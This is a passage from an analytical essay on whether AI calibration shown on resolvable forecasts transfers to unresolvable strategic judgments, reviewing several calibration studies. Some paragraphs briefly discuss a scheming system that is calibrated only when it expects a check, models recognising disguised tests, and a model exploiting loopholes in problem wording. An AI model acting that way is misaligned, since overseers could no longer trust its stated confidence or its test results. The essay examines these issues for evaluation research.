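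Even if the official knew the overall share of right answers, they couldn't tell whether the system was well calibrated. Suppose the system gives 75% to half of its unsettled judgments and 25% to the other half, and the official learns that half of all the judgments are right. The system may be perfectly calibrated, or it may be right on only a quarter of the claims it gave 75% and three quarters of those it gave 25%. Afrin and Shihab use this example to show that the same scores and accuracy are compatible with a calibration error of either zero or 50 points.

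### When the mix of questions changes

A record can mislead even if the system handles each kind of question equally well in both sets. Suppose 90% of the settled questions are routine, such as whether a statistics office will publish its figures on schedule, and the system is right on 85% of them. The other 10% are contested questions with little precedent and experts on both sides, and it is right on 35% of those. It states 80% confidence on all of them. Its overall accuracy is

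$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.80$$

and it looks perfectly calibrated. If the unsettled judgments are all contested, its "80%" means 35%.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a program that estimates whether a small language model's answers are correct. For one group of answers about computer security, the program's average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Questions of strategy and ethics usually have several plausible answers, so confidence that matches accuracy on average across mixed questions may not match it on these.

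If the official knows the mix, she can correct for it. With 60% contested judgments and 40% routine ones, she should expect $0.6 \times 0.35 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.55$, or 55% right. Afrin and Shihab state that such reweighting works when the system does equally well on the same kind of question in both sets and every kind in the new set also occurs in the old one. In their own experiments, a simple program could almost always tell from the wording which domain a question came from, which left no overlap for the reweighting to use. Such a program could just as easily tell a forecasting question with a deadline from a question about fair wages.

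Reweighting also fails if the relation between confidence and correctness changes from one set of questions to the next. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) hints at how easily this can happen. One of its methods for estimating confidence worked well on questions like those it was fitted to, but did worse than the model's raw probabilities when it was fitted on one area of mathematics and used on another.

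### Tests that narrow the doubt

Testers can look for this kind of problem by checking calibration within subgroups. A system is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. In the example above, splitting the questions into routine and contested would reveal the problem.

Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that a system that passes on a set of groups stays roughly calibrated on any new population that testers could produce by reweighting those groups, provided the relation between questions and outcomes stays the same. The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the bound divides the tolerance by the group's share. The contested questions make up 10% of the total and are 45 points off, so they add only 4.5 points to the overall error, and a tester who tolerates 5 points from any group would pass the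 system. On a population of contested questions alone, passing therefore guarantees only that the error is less than 50 points.

Stricter tests take a lot of data. If each group needs about 140 independent claims at 80%, ten separate groups need about 1,400 at that confidence level alone, roughly the size of the whole BTF-2 benchmark. Testers can check only the groups they think of, and only if events settle some of the questions in each. Even perfect calibration in every group isn't enough if the relation itself changes. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), no single predictor is then generally best for every new population.

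Holding out a whole domain is a harsher test than splitting the questions at random. Testers adjust the system's confidence using questions on, say, elections, markets and wars, then measure its calibration on public health questions, which they left out of the adjustment. They repeat this with each domain in turn. If the system is well calibrated on the held-out domain, its calibration can carry over to a new subject, which a random split would not show. Failure shows that its calibration depends on having checked answers from the domain being tested.

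Even if the system does well in all eight domains when each is held out, it may do worse on the unsettled judgments. If those judgments were like a ninth domain drawn at random from the same pool, there would be a one-in-nine chance that the system did worse on them than in any of the eight. But they aren't a random draw, because the questions in the other eight domains can all be settled.

The usual remedy for a failed transfer is to check some answers in the new domain. In Afrin and Shihab's study, a correction based on 16 such answers did slightly better on average than the best one fitted to other domains. Guaranteeing a low error rate requires more checked answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that lets a model answer only if its error rate is demonstrably below a limit. With 25 checked answers,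 the method couldn't certify an error rate below 10% even if all 25 were right, because a system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 7% chance of getting 25 in a row right. No answers have been checked for the official's unsettled judgments.

Another approach is to order domains by their distance from forecasting and see whether calibration error grows with that distance. The series might run from strikes next month to events next year to policy effects that economists estimate later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests two further kinds of task that would fit towards the far end: research finished after the model's training data ended, and work that experts can judge but laypeople can't.

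An error that grows along the series is a serious warning, but it's hard to know how large the error will be for judgments beyond the last domain that anyone can check. Suppose the gap between confidence and accuracy is 3 points in the first domain, 5 in the second and 8 in the third, and the official places her unsettled judgments at step six. A straight line through these gaps predicts a gap of about 15 points at step six, and an exponential curve predicts about 35, though both fit the data to within half a point. An error that stays flat is encouraging, but it could still rise after the last domain.

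There is also no agreed measure of the distance between domains, and an apparent effect of distance may be an effect of difficulty. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Testers should therefore compare near and far domains using questions that the system gets right equally often in both.

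Comparing two systems' probabilities can reveal miscalibration even when no outcomes are known. Suppose two systems assess the same 500 unsettled claims, and one gives them an average probability of 80% and the other 65%. They can't both be calibrated, because that would require both 80% and 65% of the claims to be true. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use contradictions like this to improve a strong but badly calibrated model with the help of a weaker one. Their guarantee depends on the weaker model being at least close to calibrated on the questions concerned, which nobody can verify here. Agreement between the systems is only weak evidence that they are calibrated, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

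### Whether the system expects a check

A model can easily recognise a forecasting question by its resolution date, its written resolution rule and, usually, its request for a number. If developers train the model on forecasts with a proper scoring rule and on ordinary advice with human ratings, it may learn to give careful probabilities in forecasts but sound sure when giving advice. This could happen without any intention to deceive, although a scheming system would have a reason to do it deliberately. Either way, an official could not assume that an 80% in a memo is as reliable as an 80% in a forecasting test.

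Testers can use questions that events will settle to check whether a system is equally well calibrated when it doesn't expect a check. They randomly choose half of a large set of questions to present as scored forecasts, and place the other half in everyday requests, such as one for a briefing on the railways that includes the chance of a strike. Because the split is random, a consistent difference in calibration must come from the presentation. With the usual error rates, testers need about 290 claims made with 80% confidence in each half to detect that accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in the everyday requests.

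Tests can be hard to disguise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an AI research agent that names a test file scheming_test.py and so reveals its purpose to the model under test. For many unsettled judgments, no disguise is possible. When asked whether a strike was just, a capable system can infer that no event will reveal the answer. Testers therefore can't make it expect a check on that answer, although they can vary whether it expects one on a forecast about a strike.

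### What a reward model's uncertainty measures

The same conditions apply to a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences. Some researchers want reward models to output uncertainty estimates as well, so that training can avoid answers with doubtful scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to produce these estimates. In one common method, developers train several copies of the reward model, or of its final layers, and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. On RewardBench, a standard test set, the methods had average calibration errors below 10 percentage points, and no method was best throughout.

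In this test, however, $Y$ is whether the data set lists an answer as the preferred one. Copies trained on the same ratings will tend to agree on any mistake all the raters make, so the reported uncertainty may be lowest where the raters are most consistently wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and raters prefer the right one with probability $a$, however confident the reward model is. If its 80% is perfectly calibrated for the raters' choices, the chance that the favoured answer is right is

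$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$$

That comes to 74% with raters who are right 90% of the time, 56% with raters who are right 60% of the time, and 44% with raters who are right only 40% of the time because a common fallacy misleads them. On an unsettled judgment, nobody knows how often the raters are right ($a$).

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) comes closer to testing such scores against the truth, though it uses mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked at once. It examines process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely the final answer is to be correct. Their estimates were too high on average, especially for solutions by weaker language models and for harder competition problems. The same score can therefore correspond to different chances of being correct, depending on which model wrote the solution.

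Neither paper compares a reward model's confidence with events that happened after it gave its scores. Testers could do this by collecting pairs of memos that make opposite forecasts about the same dated event, recording the probability the reward model assigns to each memo being the better one, and waiting for the outcome. They could then check how often the forecasts it favored at 80% came true. All three conditions would still have to hold for the result to carry over to memos about fairness.

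### When a proxy stands in for the real task

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses the same inference as a training problem. It distinguishes the true task, which developers want a system to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In its example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

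According to the paper, training on a proxy works only under three conditions. Performance on the proxy must reliably indicate performance on the true task, which the paper calls tight coupling. Both this coupling and the performance itself must also hold when the system moves from training to actual use. The paper treats this move as a lesser concern because developers can continue training on data from actual use. They can't do this for unresolvable judgments, because using the system never produces an outcome to train on.

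The link between the tasks is harder to establish. A model that predicts the results of honesty tests well has learned how models behave in those tests, which may have little to do with honesty if the tests are poor. Similarly, a system that learns how rarely institutions carry out announced plans within a few months will score better on forecasting questions without getting better at judging whether a plan is wise.

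The paper also responds to the common argument that models trained largely on checkable tasks will become good at fuzzier ones too, as they have with writing. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. Their skill at writing is therefore weak evidence that skill carries over to tasks people judge badly.

The paper describes two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when it will work, or they could find better ways to evaluate the true task, which is the aim of scalable oversight. Both would provide information that a longer forecasting record can't.

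### Trust earned in adjacent fields

The best reply to the two-ministries argument is that people earn trust in the same way. A minister who has watched an adviser correctly predict strikes, votes and budget figures for ten years will also listen to her on whether a union was bluffing. The minister can't check that judgment, and the argument applies to the adviser as much as to any AI system. If the argument were a reason to ignore the system, it would also be a reason to ignore her, and the minister needs advice from someone.

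The reply is right that a track record is evidence. Suppose the official initially considers three hypotheses about the system equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Right on forecasts at 80% | Right on unsettled judgments at 80% | Probability before the record | Probability after 400 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated everywhere | 80% | 80% | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Calibrated only on forecasts | 80% | 60% | 1/3 | 1/2 |
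| Overconfident everywhere | 60% | 60% | 1/3 | almost 0 |

The record practically rules out general overconfidence. She should now expect 70% of the unsettled judgments to be right, up from 67%, so she can trust the system somewhat more. But the first two hypotheses predict the same forecasting record, so they remain equally likely however long the record gets. How much she should trust the system depends mostly on how likely she thought it was, before seeing any forecasts, that its calibration would carry over.

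She has more evidence about a human adviser, because she has known many people and has some idea of how often good judgment about one subject goes with good judgment about another. She has much less experience of AI systems, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that their mistakes may not resemble human ones. Even among people, trust across fields relies partly on later correction. The paper gives the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and an unresolvable judgment may never be corrected.

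An AI system can be tested more widely than the adviser. In ten years she may make a few hundred predictions that anyone can check, nearly all in her own field. Testers can put thousands of questions from dozens of fields to the same system within a week. They can't include the unsettled judgments, but they can measure how often calibration carries over between fields where events or experts settle the answers. The results could give the official a reason to favour one of the two remaining hypotheses.

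## Evidence on whether calibration transfers between tasks

The system's 400 correct forecasts out of 500 fit two hypotheses. Its 80% may be reliable on every kind of question, or only on forecasts. Experiments on other tasks can help the official choose between them. Researchers can train a model to state calibrated probabilities on one kind of question and then measure its calibration on another, or they can compare how similar models behave on several tasks. The few studies of this kind have conflicting results about what carries over.

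### Training a model on outcomes

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on questions about events that had already happened. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each with reasoning and a probability. A program gave each answer a reward that depended on what had happened. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to produce answers like the rest. No human rated the reasoning. A second language model decided only whether an answer named the right person or place, and when the team checked a sample of these decisions by hand, at least 95% were correct.

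The reward included a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the model gives an answer with probability $q$, it receives

$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A probability of 0 always scores 0. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

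which is highest when $q = p$, so the rule is proper. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, an honest report can expect 0.09 and a report of 90% can expect −0.27.

Developers who train models on mathematics or programming often reward only the right answer. When Chandak's team did this with its forecasting questions, the score $S$ fell below zero, which is worse than stating a probability of 0 every time. A reward for accuracy alone doesn't depend on the stated probability $q$, so the training does nothing to keep $q$ calibrated. Overconfidence can easily make $S$ negative on hard questions. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 50% has an expected score of $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.25 = -0.05$.

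Rewarding only $S$ caused a different problem. The model answered "Unknown" with a probability near 0 on about 40% of the questions. If the model honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p^2$. Improving a guess from a 5% chance of being right to 10% therefore raises the expected score only from 0.0025 to 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to improve it. The team therefore added one point for every right answer, so that the same improvement raises the expected reward from 0.0525 to 0.11. The reward still favors an honest $q$ because the extra point doesn't depend on it. After this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

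A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated on those answers but doesn't help a ministry. Conversely, a model can raise both parts of the reward by learning more about politics without getting better at judging how much it knows. To find out whether calibration has transferred, researchers have to measure it separately from accuracy.

### From news questions to science tests

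The team produced its training questions from 248,321 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model drafted three questions per article, each with a deadline and a short answer, usually a name or a place. Another discarded the unclear ones and kept at most one from each article. More than 40% of the questions selected at that stage revealed their answers, so the model rewrote them or the team dropped them. The whole process reduced about 745,000 drafts to 52,183 questions. When the team skipped the step that removed revealed answers, training made the model's forecasts worse. *Curating the Future*, a version of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, also reports that training on the raw questions lowers performance.

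The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to the training data. It tested the trained model, OpenForecaster, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The test questions came from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster answered 33% correctly, and its score $S$ was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters.

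The team then tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). It was better calibrated than the original Qwen3-8B on all three, although it had no news articles to consult and had not trained on any of these tests. This is the most direct evidence that training on forecasts can make a model's confidence more reliable on other tasks. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence to reduce false claims, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a probability below 10%.

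But the training may have taught the model little more than to express less confidence. One question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by the end of July 2025. The original model gave a wrong answer with 85% confidence. Its answers after 400 and 800 training steps were also wrong, while its confidence fell to 60% and then 30%. Lower confidence in a wrong answer is an improvement, but a model that learned to lower its confidence everywhere would improve on every task where it had been overconfident.

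Suppose a model says it is 80% confident on every question in three tests, and is right 50% of the time on the first, 60% on the second and 75% on the third. Training on the first test teaches it to say 50% on all three. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 10 on the second test, which looks like transfer, but grows from 5 points to 25 on the third. Lowering its confidence this much helps only where the model was much too confident, and nobody knows whether that is true of its unsettled judgments.

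Researchers could test this explanation easily. They could fit a simple formula that lowers the original model's probabilities by the right amount on news questions, then apply it to the science tests. If the formula works as well there as the training did, the model has learned to lower its confidence in general. If the training works better, the model has probably learned something about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

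A second explanation is that the news questions may have partly trained the model to match its confidence to the accuracy of its recall, which SimpleQA also tests. The questions covered events from January 2024 onwards, and Qwen3's developers don't give an official cutoff date for its training data, so that data may have included some of the outcomes. Comparing the model before and after training also doesn't show that forecasting questions were needed, because trivia questions with the same reward might have worked as well. The official's argument depends on forecasts in particular only because they resemble strategic judgments more than trivia does.

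These tests also can't rule out that the model is careful only when someone asks for a number. During training, it had to predict which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would hit. Its reasoning covered how to maximize its Brier score and the need to be honest, and it correctly answered Victoria, with 60% confidence. Science tests that ask for a probability can prompt the same reasoning, but a request for a memo on the railways doesn't prompt it.

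### Transfer between kinds of forecast

If a model's general sense of its own reliability carried over from news to science, one might expect it to carry over even more easily from one kind of forecast to another. Chandak's team trained three copies of the same model on 20,000 questions each: one on questions that required a name or other short answer, one on yes-or-no questions, and one on an equal mix of the two. The team tested all three on short-answer questions.

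| Training questions | Score $S$ on questions with short answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.009 |
| Short answers only | 0.086 |
| Half short answers, half yes-or-no | 0.065 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |

Training on yes-or-no questions barely helped. Training only on short answers didn't improve the yes-or-no forecasts either. This is awkward for the official, who wants to learn something about a memo from a record on dated yes-or-no questions.

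However, the score $S$ mixes calibration with accuracy, so it may hide some transfer. A forecaster answering "Will the minister resign?" has to assess one possibility, but one answering "Who will resign?" first has to think of the right person. Practice on the first kind of question might improve the model's calibration without helping it think of names. The two sets also differ in source as well as format, since the yes-or-no questions came from a prediction market and the others from articles in *Forbes*.

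Training also helped more with some topics than with others. Accuracy on questions from the *Guardian*'s world news section rose from 21.7% to 33.3%, while it stayed at 43.2% for general sports and fell from 34.4% to 33.3% for football. The world news gain amounts to only two or three more right answers out of 20 questions, and these figures measure accuracy rather than calibration. They are still a reason to check a forecasting record by topic, especially since sports and entertainment dominate some of the benchmarks. *Introducing FOReCAst* (2025), which tests forecasts of dates and quantities as well as yes-or-no forecasts, found poor calibration overall and no consistent relationship between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

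Chandak and colleagues note that people can also learn to forecast better, based on decades of research on human forecasting. But a trained forecaster may do better because she looks up how often similar events have happened, which doesn't obviously help her judge whether a distribution of income is fair. Her improved forecasts therefore don't by themselves show that her confidence has become more reliable on other subjects.

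### Leaving out a field of biology

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration from discrimination in a test of transfer. Most of the team works at the company Edison Scientific. In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model receives a biological hypothesis and short summaries of up to 16 related experiments, then estimates how likely it is that one further experiment supports the hypothesis. That experiment's result already exists but is hidden from the model, so the task resembles pastcasting.

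The hypotheses come from three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. The team chose the hypotheses so that the experiment supports half of them in each field.

Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. However, the models' Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

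On EDB-Bio, the models' probabilities were too low on average. On the FutureSearch questions, models made the opposite error, expecting about 40% of the events to happen when 29% did. A model that had learned from those questions to lower all its probabilities would have done worse on EDB-Bio.

The team trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on 96,000 examples from all three fields, using proper scoring rules. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. To test transfer, the team then trained the same version on two fields at a time and tested it on the third. When the third field was the effects of drugs, the model kept 70.0% of the performance on the Brier score that it had reached with training in all three. When it was genetic variants, the model kept only 26.3%. (The fully trained model had a small advantage there, because about half of the test results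 in genetics had appeared as evidence in its training examples.)

The team split the Brier score into its parts and found that calibration had carried over to the new field but discrimination had not. Such a model can only assign roughly 50% to every hypothesis in the new field. This is close to what the forum commenter hoped for, because assigning 50% to claims the model can't evaluate is much safer than assigning 95%, even if the probabilities don't show which claims to check first.

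Calibration may also have carried over only because every field had the same share of true hypotheses, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who learned from the first two fields that half of the hypotheses are true could answer 50% to everything in the third and be perfectly calibrated without knowing any biology. In the original data for the first two fields, fewer than one in ten measurements would count as support. If 10% of the third field's hypotheses had been true, answering 50% would have been off by 40 percentage points.

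A model with good discrimination would have the same difficulty. Suppose it gives a hypothesis 80% in a field where half of them are true, because the evidence favours it by 4 to 1. In a field where only one in ten is true, the odds before seeing any evidence are 1 to 9, so the same evidence brings them to

$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

or a probability of 31%. The model would have to notice that the base rate had changed. When the team told untrained models to start from 50%, their calibration improved modestly but their discrimination got worse, so even a correct hint about the base rate had a cost.

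A change in the share of claims that are true also undermines fixed thresholds. An overseer might accept every claim given 90% or more because, on a test where half the claims were true, 90% of those given exactly 90% were right. If she uses the same threshold where only one claim in ten is true and the model doesn't adjust its confidence, half of the claims given exactly 90% will be wrong. An official who asks whether unions were bluffing doesn't know what share of strike threats are bluffs, and she can't count them because union leaders rarely admit to bluffing.

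### From stated beliefs to updates and choices

Even within the three fields the model had trained on, good final probabilities didn't guarantee good use of new evidence. Igoe's team revealed the experiments one at a time and compared how far each one moved the model's probability with how far it should have, judging by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. The version with the best Brier score overreacted. On average, its updates should have been only 0.41 times as large, measured in log odds. If such a model starts at even odds and one experiment moves it to 10 to 1, its probability rises from 50% to 91%. The justified odds would have been $10^{0.41}$, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%.

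Another version, which gave its probabilities in words and was trained directly on the Brier score, had a worse Brier score, but its updates were much closer to the right size, with a factor of 0.89. An official who wants a single forecast might prefer the first version. If she plans to give the system daily news from the negotiations and act on each change, she should probably prefer the second, though she couldn't learn this from a calibration score for final forecasts.

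The team also tested whether better beliefs led to better choices. They gave several models a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments and asked which one to look at next. When asked directly, the trained model chose no better than the untrained models. Training improved its choices only when the researchers built a separate procedure around the model. For each experiment, the procedure generated possible results and used the trained model to estimate how each would change the probability of the hypothesis. It then picked the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

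With this procedure, the first experiment reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for models that chose directly. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.) This comparison overstates the procedure's advantage, because the team measured the reduction with the same trained model that the procedure used to make its choices. The procedure only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 on a more accurate measure, how fast the probability of the right conclusion rose.

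For the official, the model's failure on the direct question matters more than the size of the gain. The trained model could state reasonable probabilities about a hypothesis but didn't use them when asked what to do next. If that is common, a system with an excellent forecasting record could give poor advice about which union to talk to first, even when the advice depends only on forecasts it could have made well.

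### A model's confidence in its own abilities

Much of an AI system's confidence concerns its own work, such as whether it can solve a problem or whether its analysis is complete. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this kind of confidence on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two focused sessions, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September, with web access, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

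The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved before the model gave its probabilities, three were too unclear to be true or false, and on two the model had exploited a missing condition in the wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, whereas its average probability of 61.7% implied about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
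|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time, which would have required knowing the success rate, would have scored 0.09. But the model's confidence did tend to be somewhat higher on the problems it solved. Its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain. The usual approximation gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91, which is probably too narrow because several problems were solved with similar proofs.

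In an unfamiliar field of biology, calibration carried over without much discrimination, whereas here the model had some discrimination but very poor calibration. A mathematician could still use the probabilities to decide where to start, but they would badly mislead her about how many results to expect.

The model chose the problems itself, which makes the result harder to interpret but doesn't entirely excuse it. A calibrated system stays calibrated if it selects claims only by their probabilities. But if its estimates contain a lot of random error, searching a large literature for problems that look solvable will turn up many that it has misjudged, and its confidence in those it selects will be much too high. It might have done better on problems that someone else had chosen. The same kind of selection can occur when an overseer asks a system for its three most promising policies.

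Khaitan's team also reports that the overconfidence arose because the model often found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and treated this as nearly a solution. The problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Something similar could easily happen in a policy memo, where an argument that looks almost complete depends on an unsupported step. The model runs into the gap in a mathematical argument as soon as it tries to write the proof, but it can finish a memo without filling the gap.

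The two studies tested different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model gave probabilities that were too low for biological hypotheses and far too high for its own success in mathematics. The tasks differ in many ways, including the share of true claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging its own work. But a single correction that raises or lowers all of the model's probabilities couldn't fix both errors.

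A separate correction for each task can work well. Dividing every probability in the mathematics study by six would have brought the average close to the actual success rate without changing the ranking. On EDB-Bio, a formula that Igoe and colleagues fitted to known answers made an untrained model almost as well calibrated as the trained one. But both corrections need known answers. Without them, the mathematicians couldn't have known whether to divide the probabilities or by how much.

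### What every answer key leaves open

These results should make the official somewhat less inclined to think that a system can be calibrated only on forecasts, because OpenForecaster's improvement on science and general knowledge is hard to explain that way. They don't help her decide whether calibration carries over to all tasks or only to those where people can check the answers, since she would expect better calibration on SimpleQA in either case. If she started with a probability of one third for each of the three hypotheses, and the results ruled out calibration on forecasts alone, she would then give each of the other two a probability of one half.

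All the tasks had some way to check answers. The science tests have answer keys, and EDB-Bio uses measurements biologists have already made. The open mathematical problems had no answer key, but Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify a solution once the model found one. Some of the proofs assumed geometric facts that Lean's library can't yet express. The researchers scored whether the model solved each problem. Of the original 100, 75 were still open at the end, and the study has no way to score an opinion about whether one of those conjectures is true.

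Chandak's team came closest to testing judgments without known answers when it gave OpenForecaster questions about events up to 2028. Nobody could score the forecasts yet, so the team checked whether they were logically consistent. For instance, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should add up to 100%. The team claims in the paper's main text that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the reductions in the paper's detailed table are only 15% and 4%. On the check that compares an event with its negation, inconsistency rose by 46% and 37%.

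Testers could also run such checks on the official's unsettled judgments, and a system that failed them couldn't be calibrated on those judgments. Passing would prove much less, because a system is consistent whether it gives 80% to the claim that the union's leaders were bluffing and 20% to the claim that they weren't, or the reverse.

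## Which parts of strategic judgment forecasting questions test

The official wants to know what the ministry should do about the railways, and rarely wants a probability for its own sake. Advising her involves several steps besides forecasting. The table lists all the steps and shows who does each one in an ordinary yes-or-no forecasting question.

| Step | In the railway dispute | In a forecasting question |
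|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | See in August that new rosters are angering the drivers | The author has done it, by deciding that a strike is worth asking about |
| Generate options | Offer 4%, change the rosters, bring in a mediator, wait | The author has done it, if the question mentions an option at all |
| Model other actors | Work out what the union's leaders want and what their members will accept | The forecaster does it |
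| Estimate outcomes | Judge how likely a strike is by 31 December | The forecaster does it, for the one event in the question |
| Weigh outcomes | Decide how much peace on the railways is worth | Nobody does it |
| Choose | Recommend the 4% offer | Nobody does it |
| Revise | Change course when the union rejects the offer | The forecaster does it, but only if the test asks for updated forecasts |

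Forecasters don't have to weigh how much each outcome matters, because the scoring rule treats all questions alike. A forecast that is 20 points off gets the same penalty whether the question is about a national strike or the publication date of some statistics.

The first row needs a qualification because the forecaster still has to notice which facts bear on the event, even though the question's author chose it. This can be the hardest part of the question.

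### What experts found in the worst forecasts

The agents tested on BTF-2 leave a full record of their searches and reasoning, so reviewers can see where a forecast went wrong. Liptay and colleagues asked experienced human forecasters to examine 130 poor forecasts by the Opus 4.6 agent. These were roughly the 5% with the worst scores and roughly the 5% on which the agent fell furthest behind FutureSearch's own, more accurate system. Comparing the agent with that system guards against hindsight bias, because the system did better on the same questions without knowing the outcomes.

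The experts found significant strategic errors in only 24 of the 130 forecasts. They judged most of the forecasts high quality despite their bad scores, which is possible because even a sound 20% forecast gets a poor score of 0.64 when the event happens. The team also ran the agent a second time and counted an error only if it appeared in both runs.

Some of the errors concerned forecasting technique. The agent would show that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lower its probability for a milder version too, or rely on how often something had happened in the past after the process behind it had changed. Sometimes it reached a very good forecast and then changed it to a more cautious one. In most of the other errors, the agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had said, or failed to see what they stood to gain. Liptay's team calls the errors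 about leaders and institutions dominant but doesn't say how many of the 24 fell into each group.

These are the steps in the middle of the table, which suggests that forecasting questions test something a strategist needs. But the experts could find errors only in the steps that the questions test. The questions don't ask for options, for example, so they can't show whether an agent overlooks a good one. The benchmark also leans heavily toward politics and policy, so the errors were likely to include misjudgments of politicians. And the experts didn't review the other 1,287 forecasts, some of which may have been right for bad reasons.

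### A strike that didn't happen

The agent gave the Nigerian university strike a 72% chance on its first run and 75% on its second, while FutureSearch's system gave it 30%. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days before the period covered by the question, so only a new strike would count. The union had announced an ultimatum, then the warning strike, then an indefinite one. Its president said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back".

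The agent relied on that announcement and that quotation. But at the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet again after the warning strike to decide on the next step. The agent's record shows that it found and paraphrased this remark but left the condition out of its final analysis. It also had the union's report of progress on five of its seven demands, but gave this little weight. FutureSearch's system gave more weight to the negotiations. It also cited the union's usual practice of allowing the government some weeks after suspending a warning strike, and the fact that universities close for Christmas anyway. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with a 40% pay rise on 23 December.

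The outcome alone is weak evidence of who reasoned better. Someone who at first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now be only 71% confident in FutureSearch's. The agent's record is more informative, because dropping a condition it had read would have been a mistake even if the union had gone on strike.

It also contains an error that the score doesn't show. Halfway through, the agent concluded that the answer was already yes because the warning strike would last more than seven days. Two steps later, it noticed that the strike had started too early to count. If it had stopped before then, it would probably have forecast a near-certain yes and scored very badly. Forecasting questions therefore partly test how carefully the agent reads the resolution rule, which has little to do with strategy.

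Liptay's team writes that the agent mistook bargaining rhetoric for a commitment. This part of the experts' diagnosis may well be right, but the outcome doesn't confirm it. The government made large concessions, and a union that fully intended to strike might also have stayed at work after getting them. The outcome settled whether the union would strike, but not whether its president was bluffing, which is the same kind of question as the official's about the railway leaders.

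### Knowing what to look for

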